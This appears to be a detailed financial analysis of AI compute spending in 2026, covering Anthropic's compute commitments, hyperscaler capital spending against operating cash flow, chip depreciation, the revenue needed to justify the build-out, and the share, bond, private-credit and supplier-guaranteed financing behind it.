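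Anthropic could pay for most of its compute commitments through 2030 even without revenue growth. If its revenue stayed at $80 billion a year from October 2026 until the end of 2030, with other costs at 27% of revenue, it would have about $248 billion from sales to spend on compute, plus $132 billion in cash. That would cover 85% of the $447.5 billion due by then, without issuing shares, borrowing or ending any contracts. If revenue grew by about 12% a year, Anthropic could cover the full amount.

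Anthropic would survive on those terms, but it would reach 2031 with no cash, a compute bill larger than its sales could support, and nearly $448 billion still to pay. It could not have bought any capacity beyond what it has already ordered, and investors would probably have stopped funding it long before then. Even so, the calculation suggests that a slowdown would first stop Anthropic from signing new contracts, and would threaten existing ones only if it lasted for years or if revenue fell.

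### Reasons to spend less or more

A developer may spend much less than it can afford, or far more than its sales seem to justify, depending on how much it expects another dollar of compute to bring in.

Competition pushes developers to spend more on compute. A developer with a worse model loses customers quickly, since most have no long-term contract. Developers also have to compete for chips with companies that own more of them. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". That risk is a reason to sign for capacity before it is needed. These pressures can lead every developer to order more than it would if the others held back.

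Belief in very large future returns has a similar effect but is harder to measure. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to build AI that improves itself, and the prospectus says that its business will lose to rivals if this plan fails. A developer who believes this will not judge a training run by next year's sales. If success were worth $1 trillion to the developer, a $10 billion run would break even in expectation if it raised the chance of success by one percentage point. Nobody can check such numbers, so it is difficult to put an upper limit on what a developer with these beliefs would spend.

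Diminishing returns limit how much a developer will spend on a training run. Suppose that each doubling of a run's compute is worth $5 billion in future profit. Going from a $2 billion run to a $4 billion run costs an extra $2 billion, and going from $4 billion to $8 billion costs an extra $4 billion, so both are worthwhile. The next doubling would cost an extra $8 billion for the same $5 billion gain, and a sensible developer would stop, however much cash it had. But the value of a doubling is likely to grow with the business, because a slightly better model is worth more to a company with $200 billion of sales than to one with $20 billion. A developer's willingness to spend, like its ability to spend, therefore tends to rise with expected revenue.

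Cheaper training methods have not reduced spending so far, even though they let developers train a model of a given quality with less compute. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve about threefold a year, yet the cost of the largest runs has kept rising about as fast. Developers have mostly used the savings to train better models, presumably because their rivals could do the same. This could change if customers would no longer pay for improvements.

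Inference competes with training for the same chips. If the chips for a $500 million training run could have earned the $5.40 per dollar that Anthropic made on inference compute in the first half of 2026, the developer would have given up $2.7 billion in sales by using them for training. This probably overstates the loss, because the next customer usually brings in less than the average one. Still, a developer that is short of chips has a strong reason to move some from R&D to inference, especially when it is about to sell shares and wants good financial results. Anthropic seems to have resisted this in early 2026, as most of its compute still went to R&D.

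Developers could also agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed this on 30 November 2026, with limits that would evolve and could be passed only once adequate safeguards were in place (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text, which depends heavily on pre-training. Kaplan of Anthropic replied that developers could easily game this measure and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If he is right, such a limit might move money from pre-training to post-training without lowering the total cost of a run.

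No developer had accepted such limits as binding by early December, and neither company seems likely to hold back alone. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. An agreement that covered most developers could still reduce spending quickly, because each would lose one of its main reasons for ordering so much compute. But their existing contracts would remain, so they would have to find other uses for the chips or keep paying for capacity they did not need.

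## Hyperscaler capital spending and the cash flow behind it

Much of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic have ordered still has to be built, and hyperscalers are paying for most of the construction. Until recently they could do this with cash from their large, long-established businesses in advertising, online shopping and software. The financial data company FactSet (2026) calculates that new debt equalled 9% of the five companies' capex in the 2024 fiscal year. By mid-2026 the figure had reached 32%.

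Operating cash flow could limit AI spending because it is the money hyperscalers can spend without raising more from investors. If they could spend only this cash, growth in their capital spending would have to slow from about 70% a year to 23%, the rate at which operating cash flow has been growing. With performance per dollar improving 49% a year, the computing power they buy each year would then grow 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. A developer could increase its own compute faster only by taking a larger share of the total or finding other suppliers.

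### Eight times as much capex in six years

The asset manager Vanguard gives hyperscaler capital spending for each year since 2020, with analysts' average forecasts up to 2030. It does not name the companies, but its 2020 figure is close to FactSet's $95 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, so it probably covers the same five.

| Year | Capex | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
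| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |
| 2027 (expected) | $1.1 trillion | about +40% |
| 2028–2030 (expected) | $1.1–1.2 trillion a year | roughly flat |

The 2026 figure must include some expected spending, since the year is not over. Analysts expect one more large increase in 2027 and then almost none, though FactSet notes that they have repeatedly raised their estimates and pushed back the year they expect growth to peak.

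Published totals for 2026 and 2027 differ mainly because they cover different companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up four companies' guidance to investors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extends the past trend for hyperscalers and includes finance leases, long-term rentals that accounting rules treat much like purchases. Gibson (2026), in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, reports an S&P Global Ratings forecast that includes SpaceX. The widest total is a forecast by the research firm TrendForce, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

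| Companies | 2026 | 2027 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion | about $1 trillion | Fitzgerald |
| The same four and Oracle | $770 billion | over $1 trillion | Epoch AI |
| The same five and SpaceX | | over $1.3 trillion | S&P Global Ratings |
| The same five, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | TrendForce |

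### When capex overtakes cash flow

Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that, if trends continued, the combined capex of the five hyperscalers would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. It fitted an exponential curve to each total, using quarterly filings from the second quarter of 2023, the first full quarter after GPT-4's release, to the first quarter of 2026. Capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. Epoch counted only cash payments for property and equipment as capex and left out finance leases, because a company pays little cash when it signs one.

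If capex is currently a fraction x of operating cash flow, the two will be equal in ln(1/x) ÷ ln(1.70/1.23) years on these trends. Capex rises by 38% a year relative to cash flow, so a surprise in either one changes the date very little. If operating cash flow were 10% above trend, capex would catch up with it only three and a half months later.

Epoch AI also tried starting the cash-flow curve at different points between the first quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, which put the crossing between about the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Adjusting for seasonal swings delayed it by about a quarter (Amazon, for example, collects much of its cash around Christmas). Epoch AI calls these dates simple extrapolations. It did not model how far the new data centres might raise future cash flow, though raising it is the main reason for building them.

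### The third quarter of 2026

Capital spending had overtaken operating cash flow by the third quarter. The table compares Epoch AI's crossover date for each company with the company's third-quarter free cash flow. The Oracle figure, which covers June to August, comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). The others come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

| Company | Crossing on Epoch AI's trend | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
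|---|---|---|
| Oracle | already crossed | −$5.4 billion |
| Amazon | around mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |
| All five | third quarter of 2026 | about −$31.5 billion |

Capital spending exceeded operating cash flow at Alphabet and Meta well before the projected dates. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

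The quarter probably makes the shortfall look worse than it is. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and spent $3.2 billion on inventory, much of it apparently TPU systems that it plans to sell. Without those two items, its free cash flow would have been close to zero. Amazon's deficit alone is larger than the combined deficit, and 董 reports in *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场* that its capex jumped 43% in one quarter to $77.3 billion. Since Amazon left its plan for the year at about $220 billion, its spending should fall to around $48 billion in the fourth quarter, so it may have made some purchases early. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies other than Oracle still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the last twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

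However, analysts' average forecasts now have the five companies' capex exceeding their operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, 2027 and 2028, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). After the October results, analysts raised their capex forecasts for those years by a total of $189 billion and their cash-flow forecasts by only $102 billion.

None of the companies cut investment to fit its cash flow. Amazon took on $48.1 billion of long-term debt during the quarter. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from new shares, and it bought back no stock, though it had a year earlier. Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 capex range by $5 billion. Microsoft lowered its guidance by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase.

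### Why spending can continue past the crossing

A company with negative free cash flow can draw on savings, but the five differ a lot in how long they could do so. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover its deficit for almost ten years at the third-quarter rate. Amazon's $55.8 billion would last less than two quarters at its own third-quarter rate.

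Most of them can also borrow much more. Lenders often compare a company's debt with its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation (EBITDA). FactSet puts the five companies' total debt at about $700 billion, and every company except Oracle owes roughly one year's EBITDA or less. Their combined EBITDA is therefore probably at least $600 billion. Analysts expect net debt (debt minus cash) to reach $311 billion in the 2027 fiscal year, which would be about half of today's EBITDA. The usual downgrade thresholds for the four stronger companies are higher, at 1.0 to 1.5 times EBITDA.

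Companies can also cut payments to shareholders. Microsoft returned $10.2 billion through dividends and share buybacks in the third quarter, according to its *FY27 Q1*. That money could pay for about a quarter of a one-gigawatt data centre.

The five can also shift some of the up-front cost to other companies. FactSet counts about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that they have signed but do not yet show as debts, mostly for data centres that others will own. Oracle expects $90–95 billion of capex in its current fiscal year, but no more than $70 billion after customers' contributions, according to 龙 in *甲骨文电话会*. Some of its customers pay in advance or bring their own chips. Leases make free cash flow look better at first, but the rent later reduces operating cash flow.

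### What could turn the crossing into a ceiling

Credit ratings are the closest thing to a formal limit. S&P downgraded Oracle in July 2026 to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, because of its rising capex, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Many funds cannot hold bonds rated below that, so another downgrade would make borrowing harder and more expensive. The other four are far from that point on reported figures. But Mark Habib of S&P Global Ratings warned in October that the largest hyperscalers may carry more AI-related debt than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026).

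Shareholders have begun to object. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% the day after its results, and press estimates put the loss of market value during the day at around $500 billion, more than twice the company's planned capex for 2026 (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*, 2026). Meta's shares fell 7%, and Amazon's fell by about as much in after-hours trading. Investors responded much better to Microsoft, the only one of the five with positive free cash flow.

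A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by issuing shares, but does not force it to stop building. After a 12.64% fall, Alphabet has to issue about 14% more shares to raise the same amount. Shareholders also have little power over some of the companies. Meta, for example, is creating a class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. A revolt would therefore most affect managers who want to issue shares or who can lose a shareholder vote.

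Falling profit margins would be more serious, because they would both reduce cash flow and frighten lenders. There is little sign of this so far. Amazon's operating margin of 13.9% was its highest ever, according to Amazon (2026). Meta's fell from 40% to 20%, as Meta (2026) reports, but would have been about 35% without $9.9 billion of legal costs. Interest is still a small cost even at Amazon, where it more than tripled in a year to $1.7 billion a quarter, compared with operating income of $28.1 billion.

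Any of these pressures would probably affect the weakest company first, and its rivals could take over some of its customers. S&P Global Ratings expects free cash flow for the six companies it follows to stay negative in 2026 and 2027 and recover by 2029, but confidence could change before then. Companies also could not cut spending quickly. Alphabet alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capex for this year.

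If hyperscalers held capex at its 2026 level, they would still spend enough to build about 20 gigawatts of data centres a year, at $38 billion per gigawatt. A three-month training run on one gigawatt uses about $2 billion of computing. Flat capex would therefore slow the growth of the largest runs over several years, but it would hardly affect whether someone could afford a $2 billion or even a $10 billion run.

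### Depreciation and the life of a chip

The rise in spending has so far affected cash flow much more than profit. A company pays for a server upfront but subtracts the cost from profit over the years it expects to use the server, through a yearly charge called depreciation. In the third quarter, Alphabet paid $51.4 billion for property and equipment but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation, so its operating income could rise 30% while its free cash flow turned negative.

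Depreciation charges will catch up with capital spending. About 65% of Alphabet's technical spending goes on servers and networking, which it generally depreciates over six years, and the rest goes on data centres, which have lives of seven to 40 years. One quarter's servers cost about $33 billion and add $1.4 billion to depreciation in each of the next 24 quarters. After a year of buying at this pace, quarterly depreciation on servers would be about $5.6 billion higher, ignoring old machines that drop out of the accounts. If the servers lasted only three years, the increase would be $11.1 billion. The difference between the two increases is about 14% of Alphabet's third-quarter operating income.

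Investors disagree about how long AI chips last. Hyperscalers mostly assume five or six years, but Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argues that they last three to four. If he is right, the companies are overstating their profits now and will have to report large losses on old chips later. They would also have to replace chips sooner to keep the same capacity, though what they have already paid would not change.

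The market evidence favours the longer life for now. FactSet notes that rents and second-hand prices have held up for Nvidia's H100 and the older A100. Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said that customers took every GPU whose contract ended in the June-to-August quarter at prices 20% above the original contract, and that most of those chips were at least four years old. Oracle has a financial interest in this conclusion, and a single quarter's contracts are a small sample, but customers would be unlikely to pay those prices if chips were worthless after three years.

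Old chips may be holding their value mainly because buyers cannot get enough new ones. Cottier and colleagues estimate that hardware keeps 72% of its value from one year to the next, which would leave a four-year-old chip worth about 27% of its purchase price. Prices could return to about that level once supply catches up. Owners might still keep the chips running, because running costs are only about a tenth of a data centre's yearly cost. Rents could fall by nearly 90% before switching the chips off would save money. If electricity is scarce, though, owners may replace working chips early to use the same power for faster ones.

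How long chips last matters more as they take up more of the budget. FactSet expects processors and servers to make up about 60% of hyperscaler capex in 2026, up from 43% in 2022. A larger share of future capex will therefore go to replacements, which companies can't postpone for long without losing capacity.

### How much revenue the build-out needs

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made the best-known estimate of the revenue needed to pay for this spending. He started with a year's sales of Nvidia's data centre chips and doubled them to cover energy, buildings and other data centre costs. He then doubled that figure so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% gross margin. In 2023, he calculated that $50 billion of chip sales required $200 billion of revenue. By mid-2024 he had raised the figures to $150 billion and $600 billion, and he argued that actual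 AI revenue was far too small.

Cahn's first version described the result as the revenue that one year's chips must bring in over their lifetime. People often read it as the revenue that AI must earn every year, but the two are equal only when annual chip purchases stay constant. When purchases nearly double each year, as they have recently, the revenue needed now is much smaller than that result.

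Later estimates of the revenue needed used different methods. In 2025 the bank JPMorgan estimated that AI would need about $650 billion of revenue a year to give investors a 10% return on spending through 2030. The consultancy Bain used the ratio of capex to revenue that cloud companies can sustain to estimate that the industry would need $2 trillion of revenue a year by 2030.

FactSet estimates that the five hyperscalers will spend $380 billion on processors and servers in 2026. Cahn's multiplication turns this into $1.5 trillion over the life of the equipment, or about $300 billion a year if it lasts five years. The costs from the first section of this reference allow a slightly more careful version:

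customer revenue needed per year = AI capex × yearly cost per dollar of capex ÷ share of revenue spent on computing

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $8.5 billion a year to own and run, including a return for investors, so each dollar of capex has to earn about 22 cents a year. This section assumes that 58% of revenue is spent on computing, as at Anthropic in the third quarter. It counts as AI capex everything the hyperscalers spent above $155 billion a year, roughly their level in 2022 and 2023.

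| Equipment bought in | AI capex | Yearly cost of computing | Customer revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.6 trillion | $139 billion | $240 billion |
| 2024 to 2026 | $1.0 trillion | $217 billion | $370 billion |
| 2024 to 2027, as expected | $1.9 trillion | $428 billion | $740 billion |

The middle row would be about $570 billion if computing equipment lasted three years, and $310 billion if it lasted seven.

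Exponential View put total generative AI revenue at close to $200 billion a year in August 2026. Revenue would have to grow about 1.9-fold to pay for everything bought up to the end of 2026, and 3.7-fold to pay for 2027's purchases as well. Much of this equipment will start running only some months after the hyperscalers pay for it, so the 3.7-fold growth would be needed by about the second half of 2028, which works out to roughly 1.9× a year. That is slower than in any recent year, and slightly below the two- to threefold growth that seems likely for OpenAI and Anthropic over the next twelve months. If growth fell to 1.5× a year, revenue would reach only about $450 billion by then, and someone would earn a much lower return than planned.

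One reply to Cahn is that AI earns money that isn't labeled as AI revenue. Meta sells little AI directly, but 王 notes that better algorithms already increase its advertising revenue. That revenue rose 26% from a year earlier in the third quarter, as Meta showed 10% more ads at prices 14% higher, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). The increase is worth $52 billion a year. At 22 cents per dollar, Meta has to earn around $31 billion a year on its 2026 capex of about $140 billion. Ignoring other costs, AI would have to produce about 60% of the year's advertising growth to pay for the year's capex. Nobody outside Meta can separate the effect of AI from the ordinary growth of online advertising, but 60% seems high for one year. It would be easier to reach if the gains continued while the equipment was in use.

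The increase in cloud computing revenue is a larger sum. Third-quarter revenue rose 39% from a year earlier at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Together they brought in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter a year earlier, or nearly $160 billion at an annual rate. Some of that increase came from ordinary computing that customers buy alongside AI. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that companies that invest in AI also use more of AWS's other services.

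AWS may be growing just fast enough to justify its costs. 董 writes that each dollar AWS gains comes with nearly $4 of new spending. If that dollar is yearly revenue that lasts as long as the equipment, AWS gains about 25 cents of revenue a year for each dollar it spends, slightly more than the 22 cents that Epoch AI's cost figures imply it needs.

Much of the growth in cloud revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing power with money from their own sales and from investors. Adding cloud revenue to the developers' revenue would therefore count some money twice. The two companies account for about 40% of the $2.5 trillion in future orders at Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence figures reported by 金融界. If the two developers' sales fell short of expectations, the hyperscalers' cash flow could weaken just as the bills for the new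 data centres arrived.

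## Raising outside money through shares, debt and supplier guarantees

Hyperscalers that are short of free cash and developers that spend more than their sales bring in need to raise money from investors in exchange for a claim on later revenue. Shareholders get part of the company's future earnings, while lenders get fixed payments. Chip suppliers buy shares and make loans, and they also guarantee loans from other lenders.

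### Selling shares

When a developer sells shares, the amount it raises equals the fraction of the company sold multiplied by the valuation investors give the whole company. Most of the growth in these amounts since 2025 comes from higher valuations.

| Share sale | Money raised | Valuation | Fraction sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13% |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7% |
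| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 7% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $118 billion | $1.5 trillion | 8% |

The last row is Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from public investors, before fees, and another $26.0 billion from seven suppliers that bought shares at the same price (Anthropic, 2026). The total of $117.6 billion is nine times what it raised in September 2025, for about the same fraction of the company. InterCapital estimates that Anthropic had raised about $133 billion privately before the listing.

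Investors valued Anthropic at about 21 times its annualised revenue in May and 19 times in November. At those valuations, each extra dollar of annualised revenue let the company raise roughly another $1.40 by selling 7–8% of itself. A slowdown would reduce the amount it could raise both because revenue would be lower than otherwise and because investors pay a lower multiple for a company that grows more slowly. If annualised revenue stayed at $80 billion and the multiple fell to 10, selling 8% of the company would raise $64 billion.

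Anthropic priced its IPO shares above the range it had proposed, even though the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology-heavy companies, had lost $2.5 trillion of value in one day two weeks earlier, in early November. It raised $81.3 billion before the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX at the same stage in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The price was disappointing only against earlier hopes, such as the $2 trillion valuation mentioned in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), which also describes OpenAI's current target of $1.25 trillion as reduced.

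If Anthropic's sales stayed flat at $80 billion a year, its revenue and the cash it held in June would cover 85% of the $447.5 billion in commitments due by the end of 2030. The proceeds of its listing would raise that to about 111%.

### Bonds and private credit

Large companies usually borrow by selling bonds, which investors can trade. The hyperscalers had sold nearly $160 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026 by about September, as 董 reports in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, an account of reporting by The Information. Riskier borrowers had sold about $55 billion of AI-related high-yield (junk) bonds. Many of these borrowers build data centres and rent them to better-known companies.

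In private credit, asset managers such as Apollo and Blackstone lend money they manage for insurers and other institutions, negotiating each loan directly with the borrower. They can tailor the terms to one unusual asset, such as a set of Google's TPUs that a single customer will use.

### How lenders pay for Anthropic's chips

In June 2026, Apollo (2026) announced a financing platform with Broadcom and Blackstone, whose first deal was for Anthropic's chips. A special purpose company, AI XPV Platform, borrows $34.5 billion, buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. According to Epoch AI, the lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and should have released around $24 billion by summer 2027. Their claim is on a company that owns only the racks and the lease, so they do not compete with Anthropic's other creditors.

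The debt comes in three tranches, which are layers with different rights to repayment.

| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee | Repaid after a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | US Treasury yield + 1 point | yes | before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes | before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no | after A1 and A2 |

Banks bought the A1 notes, according to The Paypers, which cites the Financial Times. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that other investors took about half of the total debt, so the risk has spread beyond the firms that arranged the deal.

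If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Sale proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 holders, and the B holders get whatever is left. If the proceeds don't cover what the A1 and A2 holders are owed, Broadcom pays the difference, up to a reported $29 billion.

A rough calculation suggests why the lenders wanted a guarantee. Suppose AI XPV spends the full $34.5 billion on racks at the start, and Anthropic repays it in five equal yearly payments at an average interest rate of 6%. Suppose also that the racks lose 28% of their value each year, as Cottier and colleagues estimated for AI hardware in general.

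| Years into the lease | Debt outstanding | Value of racks | Value if resale prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28.4 billion | $24.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 2 | $21.9 billion | $17.9 billion | $8.9 billion |
| 3 | $15.0 billion | $12.9 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 4 | $7.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $4.6 billion |

In ordinary conditions the racks would be worth up to $4 billion less than the debt. That gap is close to the size of the B notes, so the A1 and A2 holders would be fairly safe even without Broadcom's guarantee. But Anthropic is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, which would probably also lower chip prices. If chip prices halved, the shortfall after one year would be $16 billion, and Broadcom would owe most of it.

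### What the interest rates reveal

The 5.75% rate mostly reflects Broadcom's credit risk, because the A2 holders lose money only if Anthropic stops paying and either Broadcom fails to cover the loss or the loss exceeds Broadcom's maximum.

The 8.5% rate more closely reflects Anthropic's own risk. If investors expected the same return from both notes, B holders expected to lose about 2.5% more of their money each year. That implies a 12% chance of default over five years if they would lose everything in a default, or about 23% if they would recover half. Lenders usually want extra interest for taking risk, on top of covering expected losses, so their actual estimates of the chance of default were probably lower.

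This calculation also can't isolate the guarantee's value, because A2 holders both have the guarantee and are repaid first. Epoch AI therefore treats the 2.75-percentage-point difference as an upper limit on the guarantee's value.

Neither rate shows how much more money was available. Investors lent $4.5 billion at 8.5% without a guarantee, but nobody tested whether they would have lent $34.5 billion on the same terms. They might have wanted a higher rate, such as 10%, or refused.

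A refusal to lend would matter far more than a higher interest rate. If all the notes paid 8.5% instead of 5.75%, yearly payments on a five-year loan would rise by 8%, or about $0.6 billion. At 12%, they would be 18% higher than at 5.75%, because most of each payment repays the price of the chips. Interest rates affect payments on buildings more because those loans run longer. On a 15-year loan, going from 5.75% to 8.5% raises the yearly payment by 19%.

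### Google's support for the data centres

Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to construct the buildings that will house the TPUs. Fluidstack, a data centre company, will rent the space and supply it to Anthropic.

| Site | Developer | Computing capacity | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
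| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

Google protects the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a single payment towards the debt. In return, it received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

The Lake Mariner debt still pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 notes, even though Google is at least as strong a company as Broadcom. Epoch AI suggests that lenders were worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise. Google's support starts only when the lease does, so until a building is finished, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to complete it.

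### Whether the method can keep growing

Based on these deals, Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to limit frontier training soon. It expects later loans to become larger and cheaper as lenders see the first ones repaid. It also notes that the deals involved many lenders and several developers, so the evidence doesn't rest on one exceptional transaction.

The deals are a slightly weaker test than they appear. Epoch AI compares the debt with Anthropic's annualised revenue in November 2025, which was less than $9 billion when Anthropic announced the expansion. But the chip financing, which is over two thirds of the debt, became public only in June 2026, when annualised revenue had passed $47 billion. Epoch AI dates much of the financing to early 2026, so lenders may have agreed to the main terms before June. They would still have seen part of the revenue growth before committing to the final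 contract.

Guarantees may be harder to scale up than loans. The platform's sponsors want it to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At about $34.5 billion per gigawatt, that would take nearly $700 billion of debt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as in the first deal, it would be responsible for about $600 billion, while it projects $230 billion of AI chip revenue for its 2028 fiscal year. Lenders would not trust a guarantee that large. Growth on this scale requires other guarantors, or lenders who will accept more of Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk directly. Anthropic's listing makes the second option more plausible, because the company now has large cash reserves and publishes audited accounts.

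### Suppliers that fund their customers

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the $125.2 billion Anthropic had committed to a five-year TPU lease, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story. Anthropic can use the loan only to pay rent on the chips, so Broadcom is in effect accepting a promise of later payment in place of cash.

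*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while it is in breach of the agreement. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so at 9% a dollar of rent deferred for five years grows to $1.56. The 9% rate is close to the 8.5% on the B notes, which suggests that Broadcom and outside lenders saw Anthropic's risk similarly. The comparison is inexact because Broadcom's notes can convert into Anthropic shares, which makes them more valuable.

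A supplier can afford to make some loans that a bank cannot, because it risks only what the goods cost to make. Suppose chips cost $5 billion to make and the supplier sells them on credit for $10 billion. If the customer eventually pays only $6 billion, the supplier still makes $1 billion, whereas a bank that had lent the customer $10 billion would lose $4 billion. Supplier finance therefore increases the total financing available to buyers, and a supplier with wide margins has good reason to offer it.

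It also ties the same companies together in several ways. capefearadvisors points out in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* that Google sells the chips and owns part of Anthropic, while Apollo sponsors the special purpose company, takes its first losses and buys its safest notes. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Micron and TSMC together bought $26 billion of shares alongside the listing. That is 22% of what Anthropic raised, and much of it will return to the same companies as payment for chips and computing.

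Critics see this as a way to make demand look stronger than it is. If Nvidia buys $1 billion of a developer's shares and the developer buys $1 billion of chips, Nvidia reports a sale that it funded with its own money. The criticism applies only partly to Anthropic in 2026, because the company had $33.2 billion of revenue from January to September and raised most of its new money from investors that aren't its suppliers. It applies more to a developer whose sales cover little of its spending.

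Anthropic could lose some of this support when it is short of money. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Certain defaults could make much of Anthropic's lease debt due immediately and restrict its use of Broadcom's $42 billion. Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing.

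### Lenders become more careful

Credit markets have tightened since Epoch AI's analysis in August 2026. All four high-yield data centre bonds sold between July and about September went for less than their face value, compared with three of the ten before them. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner building a data centre for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar. It had to pay 7.875% interest and promise to repay the debt in instalments. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* calls these big concessions, and CleanSpark had to make them even though Meta has excellent credit.

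Projects with weaker tenants paid higher interest rates. A $1.1 billion bond for a site leased to the cloud company CoreWeave yielded 9.25%, about 2.7 points above similarly rated debt, according to 赵 in *AI算力融资正被重新定价*. Interest at that rate would take about half of the $196 million in yearly rent, compared with 37% at the average rate for similarly rated debt. The owner can still make money at the higher rate, but has much less room for delays.

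In October, CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed levels, at which investors seriously fear a default, according to Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). The same week, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) reported in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* that an Anthropic-backed project in Norway faced high interest rates and nervous lenders.

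By November, some banks had become reluctant to fund further AI deals even with guarantees from the best-known technology companies, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). This is the strongest evidence against Epoch AI's view. CoreWeave's vice president for corporate development, Nick Robbins, had earlier told a panel sponsored by The Information that "capital markets will always have money" to build for customers with investment-grade credit. That prediction would be wrong if the banks' reluctance lasted.

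QTS, a data centre operator owned by Blackstone, cut a debt sale from about $800 million to $300 million, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026). Some investors wanted a higher rate, which QTS chose not to pay. Others could buy little more of its debt because QTS had already borrowed from that market several times. A higher rate would have satisfied the first group but perhaps not the second, since many lenders limit how much they will hold from any one borrower.

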